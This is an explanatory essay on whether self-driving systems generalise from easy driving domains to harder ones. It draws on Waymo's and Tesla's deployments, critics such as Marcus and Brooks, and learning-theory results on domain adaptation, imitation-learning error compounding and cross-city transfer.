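# Does self-driving generalise from easy domains to harder ones, and is there one solution for the remaining cases?

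## What is in dispute: driving domains, hard cases and general solutions

A self-driving car uses software to read cameras and other sensors and to steer, brake and accelerate in place of a person. The difficulty depends heavily on where the car is. On a dry suburban street at noon, traffic is slow, the markings are clear, and a car that cannot work out what to do can usually just stop. Driving is harder on a freeway where a road crew has closed a lane for the night, because the cones conflict with the painted lines, people are working a few feet from fast traffic, and stopping may be the most dangerous choice.

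Waymo, an Alphabet subsidiary, carries passengers in driverless cars in more than a dozen American metro areas. In November 2026, three of its cars "entered an active construction closure" on US Route 101, according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). California's Department of Motor Vehicles had seen repeated incursions of this kind, as Potter reported in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. On 11 November, the department barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways but still allowed them on city streets.

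One dispute is whether moving self-driving cars from easy places to hard ones takes more of the same engineering or poses a new problem. Another is whether one general method can handle the situations that remain once a car drives well nearly all the time, or whether each kind will need its own solution. People often treat these as a single question in public arguments about self-driving.

### Domains, drivers and levels

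No company yet offers a driverless car that goes everywhere. Each company specifies an operational design domain (ODD, or "domain"), meaning the roads, places, speeds, weather and other conditions its system is designed for. *Narrow frame provides safety*, an explainer from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, gives the example of an automatic parking feature that works without a driver, but only on one campus. A British standard, PAS 1883, sorts the conditions into scenery, environment and "dynamic elements", such as other traffic.

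Driving domains can be narrow in practice. When Waymo opened in Houston, Dallas and San Antonio in February 2026, it confined its cars to zones of 25 to 60 square miles (Bloomberg, *Waymo to Debut in Biggest Texas Cities After New York Setback*, 2026). Before the November ban, Waymo used freeways in only five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026).

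A car that leaves its domain has to detect this and then do something safe, such as pulling into a roadside parking area and waiting. Detection is easy when the boundary is a line on a map but much harder when it is a condition like "no active roadworks", because a car that fails to recognise a closed lane will also fail to recognise that it has left its domain.

The engineering body SAE International grades driving automation in its J3016 standard. At Levels 1 and 2 the software assists and a person remains responsible throughout. At Level 3 the software drives, but a person must be ready to take over. At Level 4 the software needs no such person within a stated domain, and at Level 5 it can drive wherever and whenever a human could. Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, placed the company at Level 4 in a June 2025 interview and would not predict a date for Level 5. The newsletter writer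 strangecosmos quotes the exchange in *Self-driving cars aren't nearly a solved problem*, a sceptical essay from late 2025.

These disputes depend mostly on the distinction between supervised operation, in which a person in the car must watch and take over when needed, and driverless operation, in which nobody in the car is responsible for driving. Tesla does both. Its *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) lists driverless taxi rides in six metro areas of Texas and Florida and a service with a safety driver in the San Francisco Bay Area, and states in a footnote that the software in customers' cars "does not make the vehicle autonomous". Evidence from the two kinds of operation has to be weighed separately, because when a supervised car goes a thousand miles without a crash, its driver may have prevented one.

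Driverless cars still get remote assistance, in which a person outside the car answers its queries or suggests a path without continuously driving it. When a Waymo car cannot tell which lane to take, strangecosmos explains, it can stop and request help, and a worker picks the lane or sometimes draws a path. The essay concludes that the cars are not fully autonomous. That depends partly on what "fully autonomous" means, but the software did not resolve these situations alone. The roboticist Rodney Brooks names the rate of human intervention as the key metric for whether self-driving succeeds in the United States, in a forecast he first published in spring 2025 and repeats in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026* (Brooks, 2026).

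### How the software drives

For about two decades, most developers built driving software as a chain of modules. Perception turns sensor readings into a picture of lanes and objects. Prediction estimates where other road users will go, planning chooses a path and speed, and control converts the plan into steering and braking. Engineers tuned each module by hand and specified how it passed results to the next.

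Developers first used machine learning for parts of this chain, and some systems now use it for nearly all of it. An end-to-end model is one trained network, or a jointly trained set of networks, that turns sensor data into a driving plan. In October 2025, Ashok Elluswamy, who runs AI software at Tesla, contrasted his company's end-to-end approach with that of most competitors, which he said separate perception, planning and control. Teslarati reported his post in *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*.

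Much of the training is imitation learning, in which a model learns to copy recorded human driving. Recordings of ordinary driving are easy to collect because everyone who drives a car with sensors produces them. Drago Anguelov, a vice president at Waymo, pointed out this advantage in a 2021 talk that strangecosmos quotes, but he also said that getting machine learning to cope with cases that have almost no examples was "still an open research problem".

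Those cases make up the long tail, the many kinds of situation that are each rare but together account for much of the risk. Engineers call each one an edge case. Tech Brew (2026) observed that developers have to prepare for scenarios their cars have never seen and may never meet. Yet a large fleet meets rare situations often. Vincent Vanhoucke, an engineer at Waymo, said in February 2025 that what a driver might experience once in a lifetime happens to the company's cars every week or month. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving research until 2022, calls the slow work of removing failures in these cases a "march of nines".

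### New conditions and rare events

A new domain is hard because its ordinary conditions differ from those in the training data. Snow can hide the lane markings for a whole trip. In a country that drives on the left, a system trained on right-hand traffic meets cars coming from the opposite side at every junction. Researchers call this difference between training and use a distribution shift. The new conditions are at least common where they occur, so a company that sends cars there can collect as much data on them as its budget allows.

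Rare events can happen even in a familiar domain. A car may meet a parade on a street it drove the day before, or drive into wet concrete, as a driverless car did in San Francisco in August 2023. After years of driving in the same city, a company may have only a handful of examples of such an event, or none.

In a 2016 interview, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of purely data-driven AI, did not separate new domains from rare events. He said driverless cars were terrific in clear weather in Palo Alto, but he expected trouble with snow, New York's driving style and parades. Snow and New York are new domains, and a parade is a rare event. Marcus reprinted the remarks in August 2023 in *Face it, self-driving cars still haven't earned their stripes*, and conceded that snow and rain were no longer quite the problem they had been, while edge cases had "by no means gone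 away". One critic's impression is weak evidence, and Waymo still described snow as a challenge in October 2025. But faster progress on weather than on edge cases is what we would expect if collecting data helps with new conditions faster than with rare events.

The boundary between a driving domain and a hard case depends on the place, since snow is rare in Dallas but routine in a Minneapolis winter. The closure on Route 101 fits both descriptions. Freeways are a domain of their own, with higher speeds and fewer safe places to stop, but an active closure is unusual on any given stretch. Waymo needs more freeway driving if the difficulty comes from the domain, or targeted work on roadworks on all roads if it comes from the closure.

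### Three views

The continuity view is that the methods that work in easier driving domains will also work in harder ones, given more data, computing power and testing. People who hold this view can accept setbacks in a new place, because they expect the methods that worked in the last place to work there too.

On the separate-problem view, success in easy domains does little to predict performance in hard ones, which need new methods. Even ten million good miles in Phoenix would then be poor evidence of how well a system would drive in Boston in January.

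According to the many-solutions view, the remaining cases differ so much that no single method will resolve them all. Roadworks might require more up-to-date maps, police officers might need a device that identifies them to cars, and a car facing a blocked one-way street might need help from a remote worker with common sense.

The continuity and separate-problem views contradict each other, but the many-solutions view is independent of both. Someone might hold the separate-problem view because they think current systems match patterns and cannot reason, and so need replacing in hard domains. They could still reject the many-solutions view, since a single replacement that could reason might handle snow, parades and police officers. Someone else might accept both the continuity and many-solutions views, expecting retraining on local data to make a car work in one new city after another, but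 expecting the last remaining cases to need many unrelated fixes.

### Three meanings of "general solution"

The phrase "general solution" causes much of the confusion, because people use it for claims of very different strength.

The most ambitious claim is that one fixed driving policy can work everywhere. In machine learning, a policy is the rule that maps what the car senses to what it does. A company with this kind of general solution would load the same software, with the same learned parameters, into every car, and the car would drive well in Houston, Oslo or Delhi.

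A more modest claim is that one training method works for every region. The developer keeps the network design and training procedure the same and adds data from each region to produce a policy suited to it, so a policy trained for Houston need not work in Oslo.

"One solution" can also mean a single method for finding and fixing failures. For example, a developer might search the fleet's records for near misses, build thousands of simulated variants of each, retrain the model on them and test again. The claim that such a method exists is only in dispute if the fixing step must be the same for a flooded road as for a police officer's hand signal, because every engineering firm already finds problems, fixes them and checks the fixes.

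| View | One fixed policy | One training method | One method for finding and fixing failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuity | Leaves open | Affirms | Leaves open, though holders often affirm it |
| Separate-problem | Denies that a policy from easy domains will serve in hard ones | Denies for present methods; a new method might qualify | Leaves open |
| Many-solutions | Leaves open | Can accept for ordinary conditions; denies for the leftover cases | Denies |

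On the many-solutions view, one fixed policy could still handle the remaining cases, because a single program can contain many separate remedies, but no single method could have produced all of those remedies.

### What the companies mean by "general"

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, told investors in April 2025 that the company was working on "a general solution to autonomy, not a city specific solution". He said that once the system worked in a few American cities, it would work anywhere in America, which sounds like one fixed policy, at least within a country. Later in the same call, transcribed in Rev's *Tesla Q1 2025 Earnings Call* (2025), he said that a "localized parameter set" looked increasingly likely for places with a lot of snow, and compared the car to a good Californian driver in a Manhattan blizzard. Elluswamy said the approach was still general. He likened the local parameters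 to a "mixture of experts", a model in which different groups of parameters specialise in different tasks, and added that Tesla's supervised system had adapted well to China with very little Chinese data.

A year later Elluswamy said on a call that the supervised system Tesla released in the Netherlands had the "same exact architecture and training procedure" as the American one, with more European data (Alvarez 2026, *FULL TRANSCRIPT*). On the same call Musk said that driverless operation would reach customers' cars gradually, one area at a time, since a city may have an unusually complex intersection, bad markings or difficult weather. His remark is about checking the software and leaves open how it learns. Still, such a gradual release is far from a system that works everywhere once it works in a few cities. In April 2025 Musk had predicted that millions of Teslas would be driving themselves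 in the second half of 2026. In July 2026 Tesla offered driverless rides in six metro areas, and its customers still had to watch the road.

Waymo had a reputation for the opposite approach, tailoring its service to each city with detailed maps. It now uses Tesla's word, as CleanTechnica's *Waymo Opens Up Service in Orlando, Dallas, Houston, & San Antonio* (2026) noted. Waymo's *Safe, Routine, Ready* (2025), which announced five new cities that November, describes a "generalizable Driver" and a routine for each new city. The company compares the car's performance with a proven baseline, looks for local peculiarities and refines the software where needed. It releases these refinements regularly, so cities may share a policy, but that policy changes over time. Waymo says that the peculiarities are "becoming fewer with every city", which the continuity view predicts, but the announcement includes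 no count of them. The following February, Waymo's *Ready to Ride* (2026) went a little further and claimed that "generalizable technology handles each city's unique environment", including freezing temperatures.

Dolgov's remarks of June 2025 put Waymo in the continuity camp too. He expected advances in AI to widen the company's domains gradually, and he thought the real difficulty of Level 5 was building confidence that the technology can manage any situation. Wayve, which sells driving software to carmakers, is also in this camp. According to the introduction of its chief executive in Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, Wayve has bet since 2017 on end-to-end learning, synthetic data and world models (learned simulators of how a scene will unfold) as the way to generalise. All these companies gain if investors and carmakers believe that the next city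 will be cheaper than the last, so their claims of generality are weak unless transfer experiments and operating records support them.

### What the sceptics said, and what has happened since

In August 2023, Marcus held a nearly pure form of the separate-problem view. He argued that more complicated domains contain more unanticipated outliers, which nobody can list in advance. He concluded that a car's safety depends too much on what happened to be in its data and too little on reasoning, and that the field should look for new methods. In October 2023 he said he wanted "a much smarter AI, a kind that can reason". That is one new kind of system, so his position gives little support to the many-solutions view.

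He also repeated a rumour that Waymo relied on heavy customisation, perhaps several hand-written rules for each short stretch of road. If that were true, he wrote, each new jurisdiction might need a lot of expensive work. Waymo was in 10 metro areas by February 2026 and has added more since, so whatever customisation it does has not stopped it from expanding. The Route 101 closure suggests that his argument about outliers has held up better.

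Other sceptical verdicts have held up less well. The Los Angeles Times column *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (January 2024) called the sceptics "ultimately validated" because authorities had ordered robotaxis off the streets. California had suspended only one company, General Motors' subsidiary Cruise, which gave up its robotaxis in December 2024 while Waymo kept growing. In a late 2025 essay, strangecosmos suspected that Waymo's approach involved special treatment for every street, and judged that it "isn't scalable or generalizable" and that Tesla's bet on general autonomy had failed. Within a year Waymo had opened in several more cities and Tesla had taken the safety drivers out of cars in six metro areas. strangecosmos also doubted that the work for each new area would ever shrink enough for self-driving to cover the whole world, and that question remains open.

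Brooks's position is harder to classify. His 2017 essay *Edge Cases For Self Driving Cars* describes driving in his own neighbourhood in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where a single stopped vehicle can block a one-way street. The right response depends on what has stopped and why. A gentle toot will get a texting driver moving, but it is rude to someone helping a frail person out of a car and useless against a delivery van. Behind a garbage truck, it is best to turn off at the next side street. On another morning, roadworks left him no legal way forward, and he drove the wrong way down a one-way street. He expected "thousands, perhaps millions, of unique neighborhoods" to have puzzles of their own.

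One commenter defended the continuity view, predicting that developers would meet every such puzzle, put it in a simulator and run a thousand variants of it. The number of situations the car could not handle would fall, though never to zero, and a remote worker could handle the rest. For the commenter, the only question was when the number would be small enough to deploy. Brooks replied that he could not see where they disagreed. He wrote that it would all get solved, but slowly, through remote operators, new infrastructure and new laws as well as better software, and that even partial adoption was at least a decade away. That mixture of remedies is close to the many-solutions view, and his timing has proved more accurate than that of the companies that were promising driverless fleets by 2020.

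### Does driving need human-level intelligence?

Brooks went much further in the same essay, suspecting that to handle all the edge cases, "we will end up wanting our cars to be as intelligent as a human". A forum post of late 2022, *Is full self-driving an AGI-complete problem?*, develops this idea. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system with roughly the full range of human mental abilities, and a problem is AGI-complete if only AGI can solve it.

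According to the post, mapping, lane following and obstacle avoidance are enough in a constrained city environment, but without those constraints the car has to predict other agents, some of them hostile. People may box it in, throw paint at its cameras or pose as road workers to rob it. It may also encounter sinkholes, landslides and crumbling road edges. A machine that follows the rules perfectly will do worse than a person in these situations, so a car that matched people everywhere might have to understand the world about as well as they do.

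One reply to the argument is that people do not handle these situations especially well either, so the human standard is lower than the argument assumes. Another is that developers can teach the car the rules drivers follow in practice, which are not always the written ones. One commenter had heard that drivers in Karachi will go through a quiet red light if a motorcycle pulls up beside them, to avoid being mugged. A car could learn that custom without understanding crime. The most direct objection is that a car only needs to make the decisions that people make in a few seconds, so it does not need most of what general intelligence is for. This seems right for steering round debris, but it is less convincing for Brooks's one-way street, where he had to work out that he had no legal option left and then choose which law to break.

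The argument concerns Level 5, and much of it does not apply to a Level 4 service, which chooses its streets and keeps a person on call to supply general intelligence remotely. Driverless taxis therefore do not refute the argument, but they do refute a cruder version that another commenter left under Brooks's essay in 2017, that driving as such "is an AGI activity".

The argument also doesn't support the many-solutions view, because if it is sound, the remaining cases have a single solution, though a very large one. In the February 2025 interview, Vanhoucke expressed a related but more modest hope that large AI models would speed up Waymo's work on the long tail.

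## When a harder domain is a different problem: what learning theory says

People who hold the continuity and separate-problem views cannot settle whether a harder domain is "a different problem" until they agree on what the phrase means. Learning theory, the mathematics of what a system can infer from examples, suggests a definition that engineers can test. A new domain is a different problem for a given class of models if no single model in that class can drive well in both the old domain and the new one. If such a model exists, the problem is the same, although data from the old domain may not be enough to find it.

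A developer can train one model on data from both domains. If errors fall in the new domain without rising in the old one, one model can serve both. If every improvement in the new domain makes the model worse in the old one, either no model in the class can serve both or training failed to find one that can. It is then worth trying a larger model or an extra sensor before treating the new domain as a separate problem.

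### How a new domain can differ

Sometimes only the mix of situations changes. A car that moves from a suburb to a city centre meets more cyclists and double-parked vans, but the right response to a given scene stays the same. Statisticians call this covariate shift.

In other cases, the right response to the same input changes, which is called posterior drift. After stopping at a red light, a driver may usually turn right in most of the United States but not in New York City, so the right action differs even when the view through the windscreen is the same.

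A new domain may also contain things missing from the training data. Koopman, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, recalls a perception system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because nobody had trained it in rain or around construction. He also describes a system trained only on dry days and wet days. The system has no basis for responding to a frozen road, which is far outside that data. It may arbitrarily treat a damp road, which falls between the two groups, as fully dry or fully wet.

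Human intuition is a poor guide to how much a model's inputs differ from its training data. Ryan and McDermid, in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, point out that people define a driving domain by weather and road types, while a neural network works on arrays of numbers. Fog is hard for people but need not be hard for the network. Scenes that are easy for people can also be hard for a network, and they give the example of an object detector that labelled street art on a building as a bus. A useful measure of the distance between two domains therefore has to depend on the model.

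### The domain adaptation bound

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, worked out such a measure. They studied rules that give one of two answers, such as "give way" or "go". The training data come from a source domain, and the rule has to work in a target domain. For every rule in the class of models, they proved that

target error ≤ source error + ½ × divergence + λ

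The source error is the probability that the rule gives the wrong answer on an input drawn from the source domain, and the target error is the same probability for inputs from the target domain.

The divergence measures how differently the rules in the class can behave in the two domains. Any two rules disagree on some share of source inputs and some share of target inputs. The divergence is twice the largest gap between those two shares across all pairs of rules, so half the divergence lies between 0 and 1.

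λ is the lowest sum of source error and target error that any single rule in the class achieves. It is small if one rule in the class can serve both domains and large if none can. The full theorem has one more term for the uncertainty in estimating the divergence from a limited sample, which shrinks as the sample grows.

If a rule errs on 1% of source inputs, half the divergence is 3% and λ is 2%, then the rule's target error is at most 6%. The proof compares the trained rule with the best joint rule, the one that achieves λ. In the target domain, the trained rule can be wrong only where the joint rule is wrong or the two disagree. They disagree more often there than in the source domain by at most half the divergence. In the source domain, they disagree only where one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate is at most the sum of their source errors. Adding these terms gives the bound.

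A developer can estimate the divergence without correct answers from the target domain, by training a classifier to guess which domain each input came from. If the classifier does badly, the domains are close. Measuring λ, however, requires correct answers from the target domain. In their experiments on product reviews, Ben-David and colleagues assumed that λ was negligible because a single rule for telling praise from complaint probably works for both books and kitchenware. Their estimated divergence tracked the accuracy lost by training on one kind of product and testing on another. But the bound gave no useful numerical guarantee for some pairs of products, because the distance alone was well above one half, the error rate of a coin toss.

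The bound is even weaker for driving. A large network can easily tell a snowy street from a dry one, so half the divergence is close to its maximum of 1, and the bound then allows any target error. A car trained on dry roads may still work in snow, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. The bound is more useful for separating two reasons for failure, as driving on the left shows.

### Left-hand and right-hand traffic

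In the United States, a car turning left at a junction crosses the path of an oncoming car and has to give way, while a car turning right does not. In Britain it is the other way round. Suppose left and right turns are equally common in both countries.

If the direction of the turn is the only input, any answer that is right in one country is wrong in the other. The two error rates add up to 1 for every rule, so λ is 1. The divergence is zero because the inputs are identical in the two countries.

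If the inputs also include a cue to the country, such as a satellite position, the car can use the rule "give way when turning left in America or right in Britain". This rule is never wrong, so λ falls to 0 for any class that contains it. A linear rule gives way if a weighted sum of its inputs passes a threshold, and whatever the weights, it gets at most three of the four combinations of turn and country right. The fourth makes up half the turns in one country, so λ is ½ for the class of linear rules. A small neural network can get all four right.

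| Inputs and model class | λ | Half the divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Turn only, any rule | 1 | 0 |
| Turn and country, linear rule | ½ | 1 |
| Turn and country, small neural network | 0 | 1 |

The roads are the same in every row, yet λ ranges from a value where no rule does better than chance across the two countries to a value where one rule is perfect. The claim that there is no general solution therefore depends on the inputs and the class of models as well as the road, and a critic who makes it should say which inputs and which models they mean.

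Even with the cue, a network needs British data to learn the British rule. A network trained only in America always sees the same value for the country, so "give way on left turns" fits its data perfectly. In Britain that rule would be wrong on every turn, just as it would be without the cue. Once the developer adds British data, a network with the cue can learn the British rule and keep the American one, while a network without it can improve in Britain only by getting worse in America.

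Real cars usually have cues of this kind, including maps, signs and the behaviour of other traffic. The "localized parameter set" that Musk suggested for snowy places would also use location as a cue to select parameters. But the software may not pass a cue on to the planner. Koopman compares a stop sign on a fixed pole, where a car stops and then goes, with one held by a construction worker, where it must wait until the worker turns the sign round. A planner that receives only "stop sign ahead" has a large λ across ordinary streets and roadworks. If its input also includes the base of the pole and the worker's high-visibility vest, λ may be small.

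Ben-David and colleagues also calculated when source data stop being useful. For a linear classifier with about 1,600 adjustable weights and a fairly large distance between domains, their bound implied that after about 3,130 labelled examples from the target domain, adding any amount of source data would only do harm. The threshold rises with the model's capacity, so it would be far higher for a driving network. Still, if two domains are different enough and target data are plentiful, training a separate model for each may be better. That would still be a general solution in that one training method serves both domains, though each would have its own policy.

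### What nobody can learn without data from the new domain

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) showed that no algorithm, however clever, can guarantee good performance in a new domain without correct answers from that domain. The learner in the paper receives labelled examples from the source domain and unlabelled ones from the target. A developer would be in a similar position with American driving records and camera footage of Norwegian winter roads, but no record of what a good driver would have done on those roads.

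One of their constructions places the inputs along a line. The source examples are at the odd-numbered positions, all labelled 0, and the target examples are at the even-numbered positions between them. If the positions are close together, simple threshold rules can hardly separate the two sets, so the divergence is tiny. But the correct label at the even positions might be 0 everywhere or 1 everywhere, and the learner's data are the same in both cases. The learner's error rates in the two cases add up to 1, so in at least one case it does no better than a coin toss.

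A small divergence is therefore not enough. A second theorem shows that a small λ is not enough either if the divergence is large. Assuming that the same input always has the same correct answer does not help, because no input occurs in both domains in the construction. When the divergence and λ are both small, ordinary training on source data works.

An obvious remedy is to give more weight to the source examples that most resemble the target, for instance by counting a suburb's few icy mornings many times over. Ben-David, Luu and their colleagues constructed one case in which this cuts the target error from 100% to almost nothing, and another in which it does the reverse. The learner's data do not distinguish the two cases. Reweighting also can't add conditions that are missing from the source, such as snowdrifts in data from Phoenix, and *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*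 (2019) notes that the method is inapplicable when the source does not cover the target.

These theorems matter most for zero-shot transfer, which means using a system in a new domain without training data from it. They matter less to a company that pays people to drive in Oslo for a winter, because their driving provides labelled examples. The theorems also describe the worst case, so they rule out a guarantee of success but don't show how often transfer succeeds on real roads. Ben-David and Urner proved in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that, under suitable assumptions, unlabelled data such as driving footage can replace much of the labelled source data, though the total amount of data required grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows.

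The no-free-lunch theorem is a broader result of the same kind, and people sometimes cite it against any general solution. It averages over every possible way of assigning correct answers to inputs, giving each equal weight. For each assignment in which a learner is right about an unseen input, there is a matching one in which it is wrong, so on average all learners do equally badly on inputs they have not seen.

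A driving system can therefore generalise only by relying on some assumption about how new roads resemble old ones, and the theorem leaves open whether such an assumption holds. Most of the assignments it counts are absurd, such as one in which cars should brake for pedestrians only on odd-numbered days. In the real world, the physics of friction is the same in Oslo and Phoenix, and highway engineers design roads for drivers who have never seen them before. The theorem also applies to people, yet people who learned to drive in one country manage to drive rental cars in another. The theorem therefore gives no reason to prefer the separate-problem view to the continuity view.

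### Whether progress in one domain carries over

Theory allows transfer to succeed or fail, so we need to look at how trained models behave. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, mostly to classify images. They tested each model on new images from its training distribution and on images from a different one, such as satellite photographs from later years. They plotted the two accuracies against each other on a scale that stretches out the region near 100%.

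For many shifts the points lay almost exactly on a straight line. The fit explained 98% of the variation for the satellite images and over 99% for several remade versions of standard tests. Old and new kinds of model fell on the same line. More data from the original distribution moved a model up the line but not off it. This is good evidence for a modest form of the continuity view, in which whatever improves a model on its original distribution also improves it on others.

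The line usually sits below equality, however, and this matters more as accuracy rises. Miller and colleagues offer a simple mathematical model of the effect, in which the slope depends on how much the shift weakens the signal and adds noise. With a slope of 0.7, which they use as an illustration, the model implies these error rates:

| Error rate at home | Error rate in the new domain | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
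| 5% | 12.5% | 2.5 |
| 1% | 5.2% | 5 |
| 0.1% | 1.5% | 15 |
| 0.01% | 0.46% | 46 |

Both error rates fall together, but the ratio of the new domain's error rate to the original domain's keeps growing. A company could improve steadily in both domains and still be much further from driverless operation in the harder one. The last rows extrapolate well beyond what anyone has measured, so the table shows what would follow from a straight-line relationship and does not forecast how any car will perform.

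For some shifts, a model's accuracy on familiar data does not predict its accuracy on new data. Miller and colleagues tested models that look for tumours in tissue samples on samples from a hospital that was not in the training data. Models with 95% accuracy on samples from the training hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% at the new hospital. The hospitals differed mainly in how they stained and photographed the tissue. A developer who saw only the scores from the training hospitals would have had no way to choose between these models.

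Other researchers have made the relationship reverse. *Deconstructing Distributions* (2022) describes 1,000 ordinary, correctly labelled photographs that models got wrong more often the better they did on the standard test. The researchers picked the photographs to produce this reversal, so the result shows that a reversal is possible but not that it is common. The reversal did not appear in models that had first trained on a much broader collection of images. In *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024), the reversal came from wrong labels combined with misleading cues, and it disappeared when training stopped before the models had memorised the wrong labels. Driving data could contain both, since human drivers make mistakes and a network can learn to rely on a local landmark.

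*OODBench* (2026) bears more directly on the difference between hard cases and new domains. It compares how models that handle both images and text perform on difficult but familiar images and on images from outside the familiar distribution. Results on different sets of difficult familiar images had correlations above 0.9, but their correlation with results on the unfamiliar images was −0.65. If driving is similar, getting better at the hard cases in Phoenix might not help much in Boston.

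A developer can check in advance whether the line is likely to hold. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) reports that when models' accuracies in two domains lie on a line, so do the rates at which pairs of models agree with each other, and that when one pattern breaks down, the other does too. Measuring agreement doesn't require labels, so a company could run this check with a few dozen models and unlabelled footage from a new city. The evidence comes from image classification, so it doesn't cover models whose answers affect what they see next, as a driving model's do.

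### How small errors compound

Imitation learning trains a model on the situations that human drivers get into. When the model drives, its small errors take it into situations that a good driver would have avoided, where it has fewer examples to copy and makes more errors. The model's driving therefore causes a distribution shift even within the domain it was trained on.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows how bad this can get. Suppose a drive has T steps, and the model errs with probability ε at each step as long as it stays in situations the expert would have reached. In the worst case, it never recovers from its first error and gets every later step wrong. The chance that the first error comes at any particular step is at most ε, and that error causes at most T mistakes. Adding this up over the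 T steps gives at most T²ε expected mistakes. In some problems, the number does grow with the square of T.

A one-minute drive with ten decisions a second has 600 decisions, so T is 600. If the error rate ε is one in 100,000 and errors do not compound, the expected number of mistakes is Tε, or 0.006. If errors compound, the worst-case bound is T²ε, or 3.6, which is 600 times as high. Doubling the length of the drive doubles the expected number without compounding to 0.012 and quadruples the worst-case bound to 14.4.

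Ross and colleagues' remedy, called DAgger, trains the model on its own mistakes:

1. An expert drives, and the developer trains a model on the recording.
2. The model drives, and the developer records the situations it gets into.
3. The expert labels each of those situations with the correct action.
4. The developer adds these examples to the earlier ones, retrains the model and repeats the process.

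The error rate ε now refers to the situations that the model itself encounters, and the bound falls to uTε, where u is the most that a single mistake can add to the total loss if the expert takes over immediately. If the expert can always recover within a step or so, u is about 1 and the bound is roughly Tε. If the expert can't recover from a mistake, u can be as large as T, and the bound is then no better than before.

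This is one way a harder domain can be worse even if the model errs no more often there. A car that drifts 30 centimetres can steer back on a wide, quiet street, but it may not have room to in a narrow lane between cones and a truck, which makes u larger.

Later work has shown that the T² figure is too pessimistic in some settings and too optimistic in others. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) proved in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that plain imitation can achieve growth in proportion to T. This requires a suitable training objective, a single policy for all time steps, and an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation. They also found that growth in proportion to T² can be unavoidable when the expert's behaviour varies, as human drivers' behaviour does.

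Steering is also continuous, so a model can never match the expert's angle exactly. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that a smooth, deterministic imitator's errors can then grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in a system where disturbances die away on their own. The paper also identifies ways to limit this growth, such as committing to several actions at a time or collecting demonstrations that cover a wider range of situations.

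Errors also compound in current driving models. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested six of them on 269 ordinary turns. In open-loop testing, a model's plan doesn't affect what it sees next. On NAVSIM, an open-loop benchmark, the four models with scores planned 86–95% of the benchmark's turns successfully. In closed-loop testing, where the simulated car follows the plan and the scene responds, the six models completed only 36% of turns on average. Inside junctions, one model's plans strayed more than a metre from the human path in 2–3% of frames when it started from positions a human driver had reached, and in 12% when it drove by itself.

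Small errors in heading caused many of the failures. Rotating the car by four degrees as it entered a junction made models fail between a fifth and a third of the turns they would otherwise have completed, while moving it five centimetres sideways had almost no effect. Most of the models could correct a drift on a straight road, so their ability to recover depended on the type of road, even within one simulator.

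Gao and colleagues then retrained a lane-keeping model that was not designed for such turns. Training on recorded driving raised its success rate from 19% to 51%, and a further stage of DAgger raised it to 76%. The model also improved in two simulators where it had not trained, from 11% to 56% and from 3% to 47%. Leaving out the examples from situations the model had reached by itself lowered the success rate by 9 to 15 percentage points, so only part of the improvement came from learning from its own mistakes.

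Corrective training also has practical limits. *Rectify, Don't Regret*, a March 2026 paper on predicting the paths of road users, points out that manual labelling makes DAgger hard to scale, and some newer methods use the recorded drive as the correction. Practice at recovering does not always improve other driving. Gao and colleagues gave their model extra examples of returning to the right path after a push. It then recovered from 23 of 27 artificial deviations, compared with 14 for a version trained equally long without the new examples, but it was no better at completing turns on its own.

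## How driving models perform in cities and weather they were not trained on

Researchers measure transfer by training a model on recordings from one set of cities or conditions and testing how much worse it performs in another. If better pretraining removes the drop in performance, that supports the continuity view. A drop that remains whatever the researchers try supports the separate-problem view, unless the methods had too little data.

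### From Boston to Singapore

nuScenes, a public collection of driving recordings, covers Boston, where traffic keeps right, and Singapore, where it keeps left. Naeinian, Hamza and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Cross-City Generalization in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, trained planners in one city and tested them in the other. They had about 2.1 hours of training data from Boston and 1.7 from Singapore.

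Each planner gets two scores. Displacement error is the average distance between the planned positions and the human driver's positions over the next three seconds. Collision rate is the share of plans that would have hit something. Both scores are open-loop, meaning the car doesn't carry out the plan, so a bad plan never takes it into a worse situation. Dividing a planner's score in the new city by its score in the city it was trained on gives a ratio, which is 1 if the planner scored the same in both.

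The part of a planner that processes camera images usually learns from labelled photographs before training on driving data. With this supervised pretraining, a planner trained in Boston had almost ten times its usual error in Singapore. In self-supervised pretraining, the network instead learns from unlabelled images, for instance by predicting the hidden parts of a picture from the visible parts. One version of this method nearly eliminated the increase in error.

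| Image network of the Boston-trained planner | Score in Boston | Score in Singapore | Ratios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 0.60 m, 0.32% | 5.86 m, 6.19% | 9.8 and 19.3 |
| Self-supervised, wide images | 0.79 m, 0.65% | 0.95 m, 0.49% | 1.2 and 0.75 |
| Self-supervised, square images | 0.61 m, 0.27% | 4.05 m, 4.49% | 6.6 and 16.6 |

A supervised planner trained and tested in Singapore had an error of 0.87 metres and a collision rate of 0.58%. The best Boston-trained planner therefore did about as well in Singapore as the one trained there, as the continuity view predicts.

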